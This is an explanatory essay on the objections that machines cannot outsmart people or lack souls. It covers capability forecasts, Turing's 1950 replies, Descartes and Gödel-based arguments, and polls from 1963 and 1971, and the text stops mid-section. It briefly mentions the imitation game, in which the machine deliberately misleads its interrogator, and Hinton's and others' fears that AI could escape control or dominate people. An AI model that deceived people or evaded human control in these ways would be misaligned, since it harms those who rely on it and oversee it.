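# Public objections that machines cannot be smarter than people or have no souls

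## What the two objections say and what a capability forecast claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program, and also the research field that builds them. Doubts about whether a machine could ever match a human mind are as old as the field. Two of these doubts recur in letters pages, street interviews and comment pieces. The superiority objection is that machines cannot be, or become, more intelligent than people. The soul objection is that machines cannot think, or cannot match people, because they have no soul.

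The two objections often do not contradict what AI forecasters predict, although they sound as if they do. Objectors and forecasters tend to mean different things by "intelligent", and the soul objection contradicts a prediction only with a further assumption that people seldom state.

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Fox News asked people in Texas and California what they thought of AI. Joe, of San Antonio, quoted his father as saying "I refuse to be outsmarted by an inanimate object," and added, "I don't think it's ever gonna outsmart us." Michael Bacon of Westbrook, Maine, agreed in a letter to the Press Herald. Bacon allowed that AI is "smarter" at taking in vast amounts of information quickly, but called this superficial. Bacon wrote that people have a deeper intelligence because they have bodies, feelings and emotions, and that "We will always be more intelligent."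 Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also argue in a book that engineers cannot build machines that surpass human intelligence. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) uses the phrase "not by 2025, not ever!" to sum up their position.

People who raise the soul objection often concede that the machine can do the task. Hershael York, a Kentucky pastor and dean of a school of theology, objected to chatbot sermons in Fortune (2023): "It lacks a soul – I don't know how else to say it." The same article describes a growing consensus among clergy that chatbots can write a passable sermon. In *Artificial empathy*, a letter to a Pakistani newspaper, Saira Atique (2026) cited research in which chatbots recognised and reproduced empathetic language better than many people do, but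 argued that this empathy is calculation, "not a reflection of a soul."

Newspapers choose whom to quote, so remarks like these are evidence of how people phrase the objections, but not of how many people hold them.

### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Bacon's letter moves within a few sentences from what AI can do, to "profound understanding", to the subjective experiences that AI "will never have". These are three separate questions, and a person can take any position on one while leaving the others open.

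Performance is whether a machine can do a task to some standard, which anyone can check by setting the task and marking the result. Understanding is whether the machine grasps what it is doing, rather than only producing right answers. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain. A soul, in many religious traditions, is an immaterial part of a person. It is distinct from consciousness, since believers disagree about whether animals have souls but few of them doubt that a dog feels pain.

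An example from Geoffrey Hinton shows the difference between the first two. Hinton is a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind current chatbots. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he described asking OpenAI's model GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4's answer was that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A compost heap makes heat faster as it gets hotter, and an atom bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Hinton believes the model had understood the analogy. He reasons that a network with about a trillion connections has to store far more knowledge than one person has, and can only fit that much in by finding what different things have in common.

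Jerry Hildenbrand, a technology columnist, would presumably disagree with Hinton. "Machinery is not intelligent," he wrote in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, and he credited all the thinking to the programmers. But both men could read the same answer about compost and agree that it was good, while disagreeing about what produced it.

Hinton admits that his view of consciousness is far from most people's. He thinks chatbots that can process images as well as text already have subjective experiences. In one of his arguments, he asks the listener to imagine replacing a single brain cell with a tiny device that sends and receives exactly the same signals. The person would surely still be conscious. He then asks at what point consciousness would stop if the other cells were replaced one by one until none of the originals was left. Someone who believes in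 souls can answer that consciousness requires more than signals between cells. The thought experiment holds performance fixed, since every device does just what the old cell did. A forecaster therefore could not use the answer to predict which tasks a machine will be able to do.

### What forecasters mean by intelligence

Forecasters mostly use "intelligence" for the first of these matters, performance, taken over a wide range of tasks. The best-known formal version comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, whether person, animal or program. Their score for an agent π is a weighted sum:

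$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Each μ is an environment, meaning a task with a rule for scoring it, and the sum covers every task a computer could in principle pose. V is the score the agent can expect on that task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the total exactly. The formula matters for the two objections because it includes the agent only through its scores and has no term for understanding, experience or a soul.

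In practice, researchers measure machine intelligence against human performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that, in virtually every field of human activity, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

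"Smarter than us" can mean better than people at one thing, as good as an ordinary person at most things, or better than an entire research field at nearly everything. Joe of San Antonio did not say which he meant, and had no reason to. But machines met the weakest of these standards years ago, and someone who denies that they can meet the strongest may still accept a forecast that they will meet the middle one. Forecasters also don't have to believe that AI will become godlike. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they also insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

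Some researchers explicitly do not require consciousness in their definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, Morris and colleagues made it a principle in 2023 that AGI need not show any characteristics of consciousness or sentience. The definition depends on what the system achieves, whatever the process inside it.

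Defining intelligence by performance on tasks has weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim usually picks the set. Enthusiasts can later narrow the set to claim success, and sceptics can enlarge it to postpone that claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds a similar problem with the definition in OpenAI's founding charter, which refers to performance at most economically valuable work without specifying which tasks qualify or what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to fix the set in advance, using a large collection of tasks that test the mental abilities of a well-educated person. It leaves out physical skills and does not claim to predict which jobs machines will take over.

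Other critics would not measure intelligence by performance. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise favors speed of adaptation, arguing that a performance test would need an ever-growing list of tasks. This is a serious dispute about what "intelligence" means, but it does little to support the soul objection, because here too an observer can measure how fast a system learns without knowing anything about its inner life.

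Asking what a machine can do, rather than whether it is intelligent, avoids much of the difficulty. A capability is what a system can do, measured by its performance on stated tasks. A capability forecast is a prediction that AI systems will perform stated tasks at a stated level by a stated date. For example, Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's forecast that AI will outstrip the world's best mathematicians within a decade. The task is mathematics, the level is above the best people alive, and the date is about 2036. (Progress has been quick. Genewein and colleagues credit AI with a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under an outside force.) Other forecasters state the level as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. "AI will be smarter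 than us one day" is not a capability forecast because it doesn't state a task, a level or a date.

### The linking premise

"Machines have no souls" and "AI will outstrip the best mathematicians by 2036" can both be true. To get from the first to a denial of the second, an objector needs an argument with three steps:

1. Machines have no soul.
2. Nothing without a soul can do mathematics better than the best mathematicians.
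3. So no machine will do mathematics better than the best mathematicians.

The second step is the linking premise, which claims that the task cannot be done without the thing machines are said to lack. The first step is compatible with any capability forecast. Hildenbrand, for example, denies that machines think at all, but in the same column he expects AI to keep advancing, to help fight cancer and possibly to lead humanity towards extinction.

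People who do hold a linking premise can mean it in two ways, and York's remark about sermons could be read either way. They may mean that a soul supplies some ability, so that a preacher without one will write worse sermons, and listeners who do not know the author will notice. That is a causal claim that contradicts some forecasts, and a blind comparison could test it. Or they may mean that only a believer can preach, so that a machine's sermon would not count as preaching however much it moved the congregation. This second reading makes the soul part of the definition of the task. Many people will find that reasonable, and it may well be right for prayer or friendship, but it does not contradict any forecast about the text of sermons. Atique's "genuine human connection" looks like another example of the second reading.

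Taken as a claim about performance, the superiority objection needs no linking premise, because it already predicts that machines will never beat people at certain tasks. A forecast that machines will do so at one of those tasks by a given date contradicts it directly, and events can show which is right. Taken as a claim about depth, as Bacon seems to mean it, the objection does need a premise linking depth to performance. Bacon comes close to supplying one by tracing people's deepest understanding and insight to subjective experience, but does not name a task that requires such insight. Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026) gets nearer to naming one. It predicts that machines will replace the personnel officer who cares little about people and cannot make sensible judgments about "special cases", which suggests that an officer who does care has an ability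 that machines lack. If so, the difference should show up in the decisions that caring officers and machines make.

A stronger linking premise doesn't depend on souls or feelings. As Genewein and colleagues relate it, Neil Lawrence argues that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much they process in their heads, and that this bottleneck forces them to form deep models of the world and of one another. On his account, a computer has fast connections and doesn't face this pressure, so it may never form those models, or may form very different ones. Lawrence is proposing a mechanism, so one can look for its effects. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing does seem, at least to some degree, to produce systems that can reason with human abstractions, but they don't claim to know whether that is enough.

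If a machine does a task that someone had said needed a soul, then to be consistent that person must either give up the claim that the task needs a soul or conclude that the machine has one. Most people would do the first, but the second has some appeal. A student columnist in The Observer (2025) set out the Christian view that human dignity is safe whatever AI does, then admitted to a hunch that "AI might just make itself a soul."

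### The charge of hubris

Hubris is excessive pride, and in the argument over AI people throw the word, or the idea, in both directions.

One assumption Hinton rejects is that humans must be superior to machines. When an interviewer asked about people who think humans have abilities that computers will never have, he replied that "we have a long history of believing people were special" and ought to know better by now. People thought they were at the centre of the universe, he said, and that God had made them in his image. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay on a later interview, reports a fuller version of his argument, in which Copernicus humbled people by moving the Earth from the centre, Darwin humbled them again by showing that they were animals, and AI is now humbling them a third time.

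This argument is weaker than it sounds. Copernicus and Darwin corrected beliefs about where people are and where they came from. The belief that people were the best reasoners on Earth was correct for as long as nothing reasoned better, and only the machines' performance, not a run of past mistakes about other matters, can show when it stopped being correct.

The other target is the builder, who is accused of arrogance. According to the Catholic World Report piece, the choice Adam and Eve made in the Garden "has taken on new forms with every advance in technology." In one version of this charge, builders are arrogant because they attempt what only God can do, and they will fail. That fits well with the soul objection. In another, they are arrogant because they will succeed and imagine they can stay in control. Anyone who makes this second charge accepts that machines can become smarter than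 people, and so has given up the superiority objection. Hinton makes a similar argument. He likens the big AI companies to people who want to develop a very fast car without a steering wheel, and he asks for examples of a much smarter thing controlled by a much less smart one.

A charge of hubris is about why someone believes something, and proud people are sometimes right. It is also unclear whether pride is the motive here. Bacon writes that people should treat AI as a slave, which sounds proud, but ends the letter by doubting whether humans are intelligent enough to use their new technology wisely. The Observer's columnist decided that the belief in a protected human dignity was "a coping mechanism" and admitted to being terrified. Finding out whether pride, fear, religious teaching or ordinary experience with computers lies behind the objections requires looking at who holds them and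 what happens to them when machines improve. The following cases, beginning with Alan Turing's 1950 replies to both objections, test how common the objections are, where they come from and which forecasts they apply to.

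## Turing's 1950 replies to the soul objection and to belief in human superiority

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The soul objection came first and the wish for human superiority second. Turing, a British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, wrote the article for the philosophy journal *Mind*. Some of his replies are jokes, and a few of the serious ones are weaker than their reputation. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the article as "propaganda", meant to make philosophers and scientists take computers seriously. In an introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Gandy's memory of hearing passages read aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle."

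### The imitation game and the Gallup poll

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it almost at once. If the answer depended on what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", it would have to come from a survey "such as a Gallup poll", and this, he wrote, "is absurd." A poll can show how people use a word. Two centuries ago, a poll of sailors might have found that most of them called the whale a fish, but it would not have shown how whales breathe.

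Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, while the machine tries to mislead and may cheat. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Copeland stresses that Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Passing is good evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may still think in some unhuman way that gives it away.

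Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket."

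Turing's predicted date was too early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, simple questions exposed the programs that competed around 2000 for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game. In 2014 a program named Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of its judges, but the trial was too small to show much about how an average interrogator would do. The level Turing predicted later came within reach. The Christian Research Journal's *Consciousness, AI, and the Imago Dei* quotes a study in which people did no better than chance at identifying OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 after five minutes of conversation.

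Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted." This prediction is about how people use words, so a Gallup poll is the right way to test it.

### The theological objection and Bringsjord's defence

In outline, the soul objection as Turing stated it runs:

1. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul.
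2. Every human being has such a soul from God, and no animal or machine has one.
3. So no animal or machine can think.

Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in the believer's terms. The premises show at most that no machine thinks now. To show that no machine ever could, the believer has to add that God could not or never would give a machine a soul. Turing disputed the claim that God could not, because he thought it seriously limited God's omnipotence. Believers may allow that God cannot make one equal to two, since that is a contradiction, but giving an elephant a soul involves no contradiction. Presumably God would do so only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough for the soul to use. The same could hold for a machine. Engineers would then be usurping God's power no more than parents do, since both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates."

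The remaining objection is that God never would give a machine a soul. A Christian who believes that God reserves souls for human beings is expressing a view about God's intentions, without limiting God's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this point more carefully than Turing does. It grants, for the sake of argument, that God exists and that people have immaterial souls, and finds no particularly good reason to think either that God would refuse souls to computers or that God would choose to give them souls.

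Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is the objection's best-known defender. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, contends that Turing's reply fails and that the objection is "not the pushover" that most readers have taken it for. An account of Bringsjord's thinking by Mind Matters (2025), a website on natural and artificial intelligence, gives a positive argument for an immaterial intellect. People can genuinely understand things that are not physical. Whatever understands a non-physical thing cannot itself be merely physical. So the human intellect is not merely physical, although people also have bodies and brains. The argument has ancestors in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who separated the images that come through the senses from the grasp of universals. (One can picture this or that triangle, but what one understands about triangles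 holds for all of them.)

Bringsjord also appeals to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook, receiving Chinese characters through a slot and passing back other characters as the rules directed. People outside would think someone in the room knew Chinese, but Searle, who knew none, would only be matching shapes. On this view, a computer does no more than that.

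A materialist will deny that it takes something non-physical to understand something non-physical. But even if Bringsjord is right, his argument supports the premise that thinking is a function of the soul, which Turing's reply had already granted for the sake of argument. The dispute is over the premise Turing attacked, about who receives souls, and proof that human intellects are immaterial does not settle it. The objector still needs a reason why a soul can be joined to a brain but never to a computer.

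In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter asks the reader to imagine aliens made of green goo who talk, build machines and make art. Anyone who thinks that people have souls should at least be open to the possibility that these aliens have them too. A machine organised like a human brain would differ from us in the same way as the aliens do, in what it is made of. Someone who accepts that the aliens could have souls but denies that the machine could must name a property that a soul requires and that the aliens have but the machine lacks.

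A soul might require a living body, but future machines may reproduce, grow and regulate themselves, and it is unclear why a soul would require life in some narrower sense. A soul might also require a natural origin. Cutter responds with the case of a human embryo that scientists assemble molecule by molecule and bring to term. That child would very plausibly have a soul, even though people made it on purpose. Cutter concludes that if people have souls, and if engineers one day build a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person, one should assign a probability of more than about 0.25 to some such machines having souls. He would not assign a very high probability either, because so little is settled about what a soul requires of a body.

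Cutter even sketches an experiment. Put two computers in the same physical state, run the same program on the same input and compare the outputs. If souls with free will were acting on the computers, the outputs might sometimes differ. Say that someone thinks it as likely as not that the computers have souls, gives a 50% chance that souls would produce a difference, and is certain that soulless computers would agree. When the outputs do agree, the probability of souls falls from a half to a third:

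$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

When they differ, it rises to 1. Real computers also have electrical faults, so nobody could be quite that certain, but the example shows that a believer in souls can treat the question as open to evidence.

None of this affects forecasts of what machines will be able to do. Cutter defines artificial general intelligence by behaviour alone and leaves it to others to say whether and when it will arrive. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment also assumes that the room gives the right answers.

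### The "heads in the sand" objection

The second objection on Turing's list is that "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing thought that few people said this so openly, but that the feeling affected most people who considered the subject. They like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to hear that it is necessarily superior, because then it could not lose its commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do.

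The objection has one premise, that thinking machines would be dreadful, and the conclusion that there can be none. The conclusion follows only if one assumes that dreadful things do not happen. Turing did not think the objection worth refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps to be found "in the transmigration of souls."

The fears are more respectable than the argument based on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the fears that we would lose our best reason for thinking ourselves superior and that machines might supplant or dominate us. These may give someone who takes them seriously a reason not to build thinking machines, but they don't show that such machines are impossible.

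Turing also linked the two objections. He wrote that the popularity of the theological argument "is clearly connected with this feeling," meaning the wish to believe that humans are superior. This is an early form of the charge that such objections stem from hubris. Psychologists could test the claim, but Turing offered no evidence for it.

### Disabilities and the machines people have seen

Other sceptics accept everything that machines have done so far but say that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. People seldom gave reasons for these claims. Turing thought the claims came from the thousands of machines a person sees in a lifetime. Those machines are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless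 for a slightly different one, so the person concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines have to be like this.

Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, quotes an earlier statement of the same diagnosis. In 1948 Turing wrote that the very limited machinery in use until about 1940 had "encouraged the belief that machinery was necessarily limited" to straightforward or repetitive jobs. In the 1950 article he compares this induction from a bad sample to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also explained that most machines could not behave in many different ways because they had very little room to store information.

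Turing was right that a poor sample of machines cannot show that machines will never do something, but such a sample can still support the claim that they will not do it soon. Someone who said in 1950 that no machine would use words properly for the next fifty years would have made a better forecast than he did. Forecasters who expect machines to keep improving are also arguing by induction, from a different sample, and they also need to explain why the pattern should continue.

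Learning from experience no longer belongs on the list of things machines cannot do, because engineers now build AI systems by having them learn that way. The claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as a blown valve, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine in perfect order prints a false sentence, as when a chatbot invents a reference. Nobody knows how to settle whether a machine could enjoy strawberries, and Turing suspected that many of the other items were also really about whether machines can have such experiences. He found that people were unimpressed when someone described a method by which a machine could do one of these things, because they thought that a mechanical method must be "really rather base."

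### Lovelace on originality

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In what became the sceptics' most famous sentence, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers argued from this that no machine can be original, because a machine does only what people know how to tell it to do, and originality means going beyond that.

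Turing doubted that Lovelace meant her remark to apply to all machines. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who in 1949 read it as a description of the machines of the time and left open whether someone could build one that learned. To those who did apply it to all machines, Turing replied that nobody can be sure that their own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He added that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated carelessly what they would do.

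The remark about surprise is the weakest of these replies. In 2001, Bringsjord and colleagues called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A machine may surprise a careless programmer without originating anything. The encyclopedia defends Turing on the grounds that people originate something in nearly every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion. If originality is no more than that, the imitation game tests for it.

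Turing gave a better answer near the end of the article, where he proposed to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange to insist that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This describes present AI well, since engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns but not the skills it ends up with, which they usually cannot explain in detail. AI systems have proved theorems that no person knew how to prove, so Lovelace's sentence no longer holds as a limit on what machines can do. One can still hold that the credit belongs to the people who built the system and wrote the texts it learned from, but this does not affect forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

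### Jefferson's sonnet

In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, compared brains and machines in a public lecture, the Lister Oration. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a piece of music out of "thoughts and emotions felt", and not by "the chance fall of symbols", and also know that it had written it. He also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. A machine could signal such feelings artificially, but he dismissed this as "an easy contrivance".

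Jefferson's argument has two premises: a machine equals a brain only if it feels, and no mechanism can feel. Turing asked how Jefferson could know, without answering either premise directly. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the same is true of another person. Most of us avoid this conclusion by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks." Turing proposed extending the convention to machines that could pass an oral examination. He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests a winter's day, it objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

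A critic in The New Atlantis answers that we accept on sight that other people think, without first judging their answers. That seems to describe our habit correctly, and the habit is reasonable. Other people have bodies and brains like mine and came into the world as I did, so it would be odd if I alone had feelings. A machine that talks well resembles me only in how it talks. Today's chatbots weaken Turing's case further because they learned to write from an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about feelings. One would expect them to talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but denied that anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the imitation game.

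Turing and Jefferson disagreed less about what machines could do than their words suggest. Jefferson's test is about why a machine writes a sonnet, which the sonnet itself may not show. His lecture is compatible with a forecast that machines will write sonnets readers cannot tell from a poet's, unless one adds that only felt emotion can produce good verse. Jefferson may have believed that too, since his contempt for the "chance fall of symbols" suggests that he did not expect much of machine poetry.

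### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes openly stated this kind of linking premise in his 1637 *Discourse on the Method*. He argued that animals and human bodies are machines, and that people differ from them by also having a rational soul. He then imagined a machine that looked and moved like a person, and gave two tests that would show it was not one.

The first was language. Descartes thought one could build a machine that uttered words, even one that cried out when somebody touched it in a certain place, but that it would never arrange its words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. The second was action. The machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding. He argued that a mechanical part does one particular job, while reason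 is a universal instrument that serves in any situation. A machine without reason would need a separate arrangement of parts for every situation in life, and he thought no machine could have enough of them. He presented this as certain for practical purposes and did not claim a strict proof.

Descartes named the tasks he thought a machine could not do as well as an ordinary person, so later events could show that he was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his article, and the imitation game is in effect a way to carry out that test.

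By then Turing could also show what was wrong with Descartes's reason. A digital computer stores its instructions, and new instructions make it a different machine without any change to its parts. Given enough storage and speed, a single computer can imitate any machine that moves between separate, definite states. Descartes could not have guessed how many states a machine might have. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000, a number with some fifty thousand digits.

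According to two more of the nine objections, this argument does not apply to people. The first is that the nervous system does not move between separate states, because the size of a nerve impulse varies continuously. Turing replied that the imitation need only be close enough to escape notice. Asked for π, a digital computer could imitate a less exact, continuous machine by choosing at random among values near 3.14. The second is that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. Turing thought that this confused rules that people follow, such as stopping at a red light, with laws of nature that describe how their bodies behave. People may obey those laws even if they have no complete set of rules to follow.

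Today's systems have overturned Descartes's prediction about language. Chatbots answer sensibly on nearly any subject, and in the study of GPT-4 people could not reliably tell the machine from a person. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and experts might have asked harder questions, but Descartes asked for no more than the dullest people can manage. His prediction about action has held up better. No machine yet handles every situation of life, such as calming a frightened child or putting out a kitchen fire, as well as an ordinary adult does. Descartes could still turn out to be right about that, but the reason he gave no longer works, because a single model can translate a letter, find the fault in a program and explain a contract, which is the versatility he thought no mechanism could have.

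Many religious writers have given up the linking premise but still believe in the soul. The Christian Research Journal supposes that people will regularly mistake AI for a human mind, but denies that this would make it conscious. Russell Bjork, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, argues that Christian theology "has no stake in the claim" that technology in this area has inherent limits. A better chatbot would not refute either position.

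Turing also took very seriously the premise that people can be telepathic and machines cannot. He believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. A telepathic person might name the suit of a hidden card correctly 130 times out of 400, while a machine that could only guess would be right about 100 times, so the interrogator could tell them apart. Turing called this argument "quite a strong one" and proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that telepathy has no statistical support today. The form of the argument was good, but it failed because people do not have the ability it attributed to them.

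### The mathematical objection

Only one of the nine objections is an attempt to prove that machines' abilities are limited. It draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred his own later result, which applies directly to machines.

For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, an engineer can build a second machine, D, that contains a copy of M and asks it, "Will D ever answer Yes?" D stays silent forever if the copy replies "Yes", and answers "Yes" if the copy replies "No". If M itself is asked the same question, either reply is false, so M can avoid a mistake only by never replying. Every such machine, however powerful, has a question like this that it cannot answer correctly, although another machine may answer it easily.

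The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. They held that for any given set of rules, a person can see the truth of a statement that the rules cannot prove, so human understanding must go beyond all such rules.

Turing had already given what he called the short answer, that every machine certainly has such a limit, but people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. The example of M and D shows how much that statement assumes. If M never replies, D never answers, so the correct answer is "No", and an onlooker can give it where M could not. But the onlooker has to know that M will never reply, even after another thousand years, which would require understanding M completely. Gödel's statements raise the same difficulty. To know that such a statement is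 true, a person has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for rules complicated enough to reproduce a human mind.

Turing accepted that people genuinely feel superior when a machine gives an answer they know must be wrong. He thought the feeling deserved little weight, because people often give wrong answers too and each victory is over only one machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, "but then again there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on."

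The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if people were free of this particular limit, other things might still prevent them from answering every question. An interrogator in the game would also need a detailed description of the machine's program to come up with the questions that defeat it, and the interrogator does not have one. Finally, a being subject to the limit might still think perfectly well.

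To outperform the best mathematicians, a machine has to prove more than they do, which it can do while leaving infinitely many questions unanswered. If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could settle some questions that a given machine could not. But their argument does not show that these include any questions that mathematicians, doctors or chess players want answered.

*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book with Bringsjord on the other, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that some part of human thought is beyond computers. Since no such proof is generally accepted, it concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI will never match human intelligence. That is fair, but the lack of a proof does not show that anyone will build a machine that intelligent. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature"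 for his own view, and that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and then playing the imitation game.

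## Surveys of belief in thinking machines from the 1960s to 1983

Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, but by 1963 pollsters were asking the public a similar question. Their results show what people believed about computers when hardly anyone had used one. Some people thought computers could do far more than they actually could, which is the opposite of the superiority objection.

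### Lee's two attitudes

In May 1963, interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966. He published a fuller analysis in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. Few respondents had ever seen a computer. They knew about computers from newspapers and from television, where computers appeared in election broadcasts.

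The press of the time took the idea of a rival mind seriously. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) reasoned that if a computer ever surpassed human brainpower, its judgments would be superior too, and "man finally will be outwitted." According to Penn State, a researcher who searched IBM's archives in 2000 found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s that reflected a similar fear.

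Lee's interviewers read out statements about computers, and people rated how much they agreed with each one. Lee then looked for groups of statements in which a person who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. The usual method is factor analysis, a search for a small number of underlying attitudes, called factors, that would account for the correlations between all the answers.

Lee found two views of the computer. The dominant one was that it was a "beneficial tool" that helped business, science and the space program. The other was that it was an "awesome thinking machine", a kind of superbrain that thinks as people do and acts on its own. Lee also found a fairly common belief that a computer could solve any problem and that its answers were always right. Few people understood how much of the work programmers did.

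He called the two attitudes "completely independent". If so, people who admire the computer are just as likely as anyone else to find it alarming, and persuading people of its benefits need not make them less uneasy. However, some versions of factor analysis force the factors to be uncorrelated, so his claim is convincing only if people's raw scores on the two sets of statements are also unrelated.

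Lee's analysis suggested that the unease came mainly from the idea of a machine doing what only human minds had done, which people took as a "down-grading of humans". He expected readers to assume that it was about jobs. He placed the computer in a series after Copernicus and Darwin, as Hinton would sixty years later, but also included Freud, who had shown that people are not fully masters of their own minds.

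Lee's results bear on the charge of hubris. Turing had suspected that people who dreaded thinking machines would persuade themselves that such machines were impossible. Lee's uneasy respondents instead believed that the machine could think, and this disturbed them. The results show that hurt pride does not always end in denial. They do not refute Turing, because anyone who had dealt with the same dread by denial would have rejected the statements about thinking and would not have been counted under Lee's second attitude.

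Unease was greatest among people furthest from computers. Lee found that among college-educated people who had no technical training and did not work with computers, those who met them indirectly, through their jobs or people they knew, were less likely to be uneasy than the rest. He found almost no unease among people who worked with computers directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had reported much the same of some 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, and concluded that the anxiety was a passing phase. But people who chose to work with computers may have been less anxious to begin with, and 60 users at MIT are weak evidence about the general public.

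Lee doubted that familiarity would settle the matter and was unsure how non-technical people would react to programs that could both adapt and hold a conversation. Chatbots have now made such programs available to the public, and since 2023 pollsters have asked chatbot users whether AI is or will be smarter than people.

### Canada, 1971

Lee described his findings in *Datamation* without percentages, but a Canadian survey eight years later gives figures for very similar ideas. The Department of Communications in Ottawa commissioned it to find out whether people would want a computer terminal at home. Interviewers questioned 1,030 people across the country in June 1971, and the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports the results.

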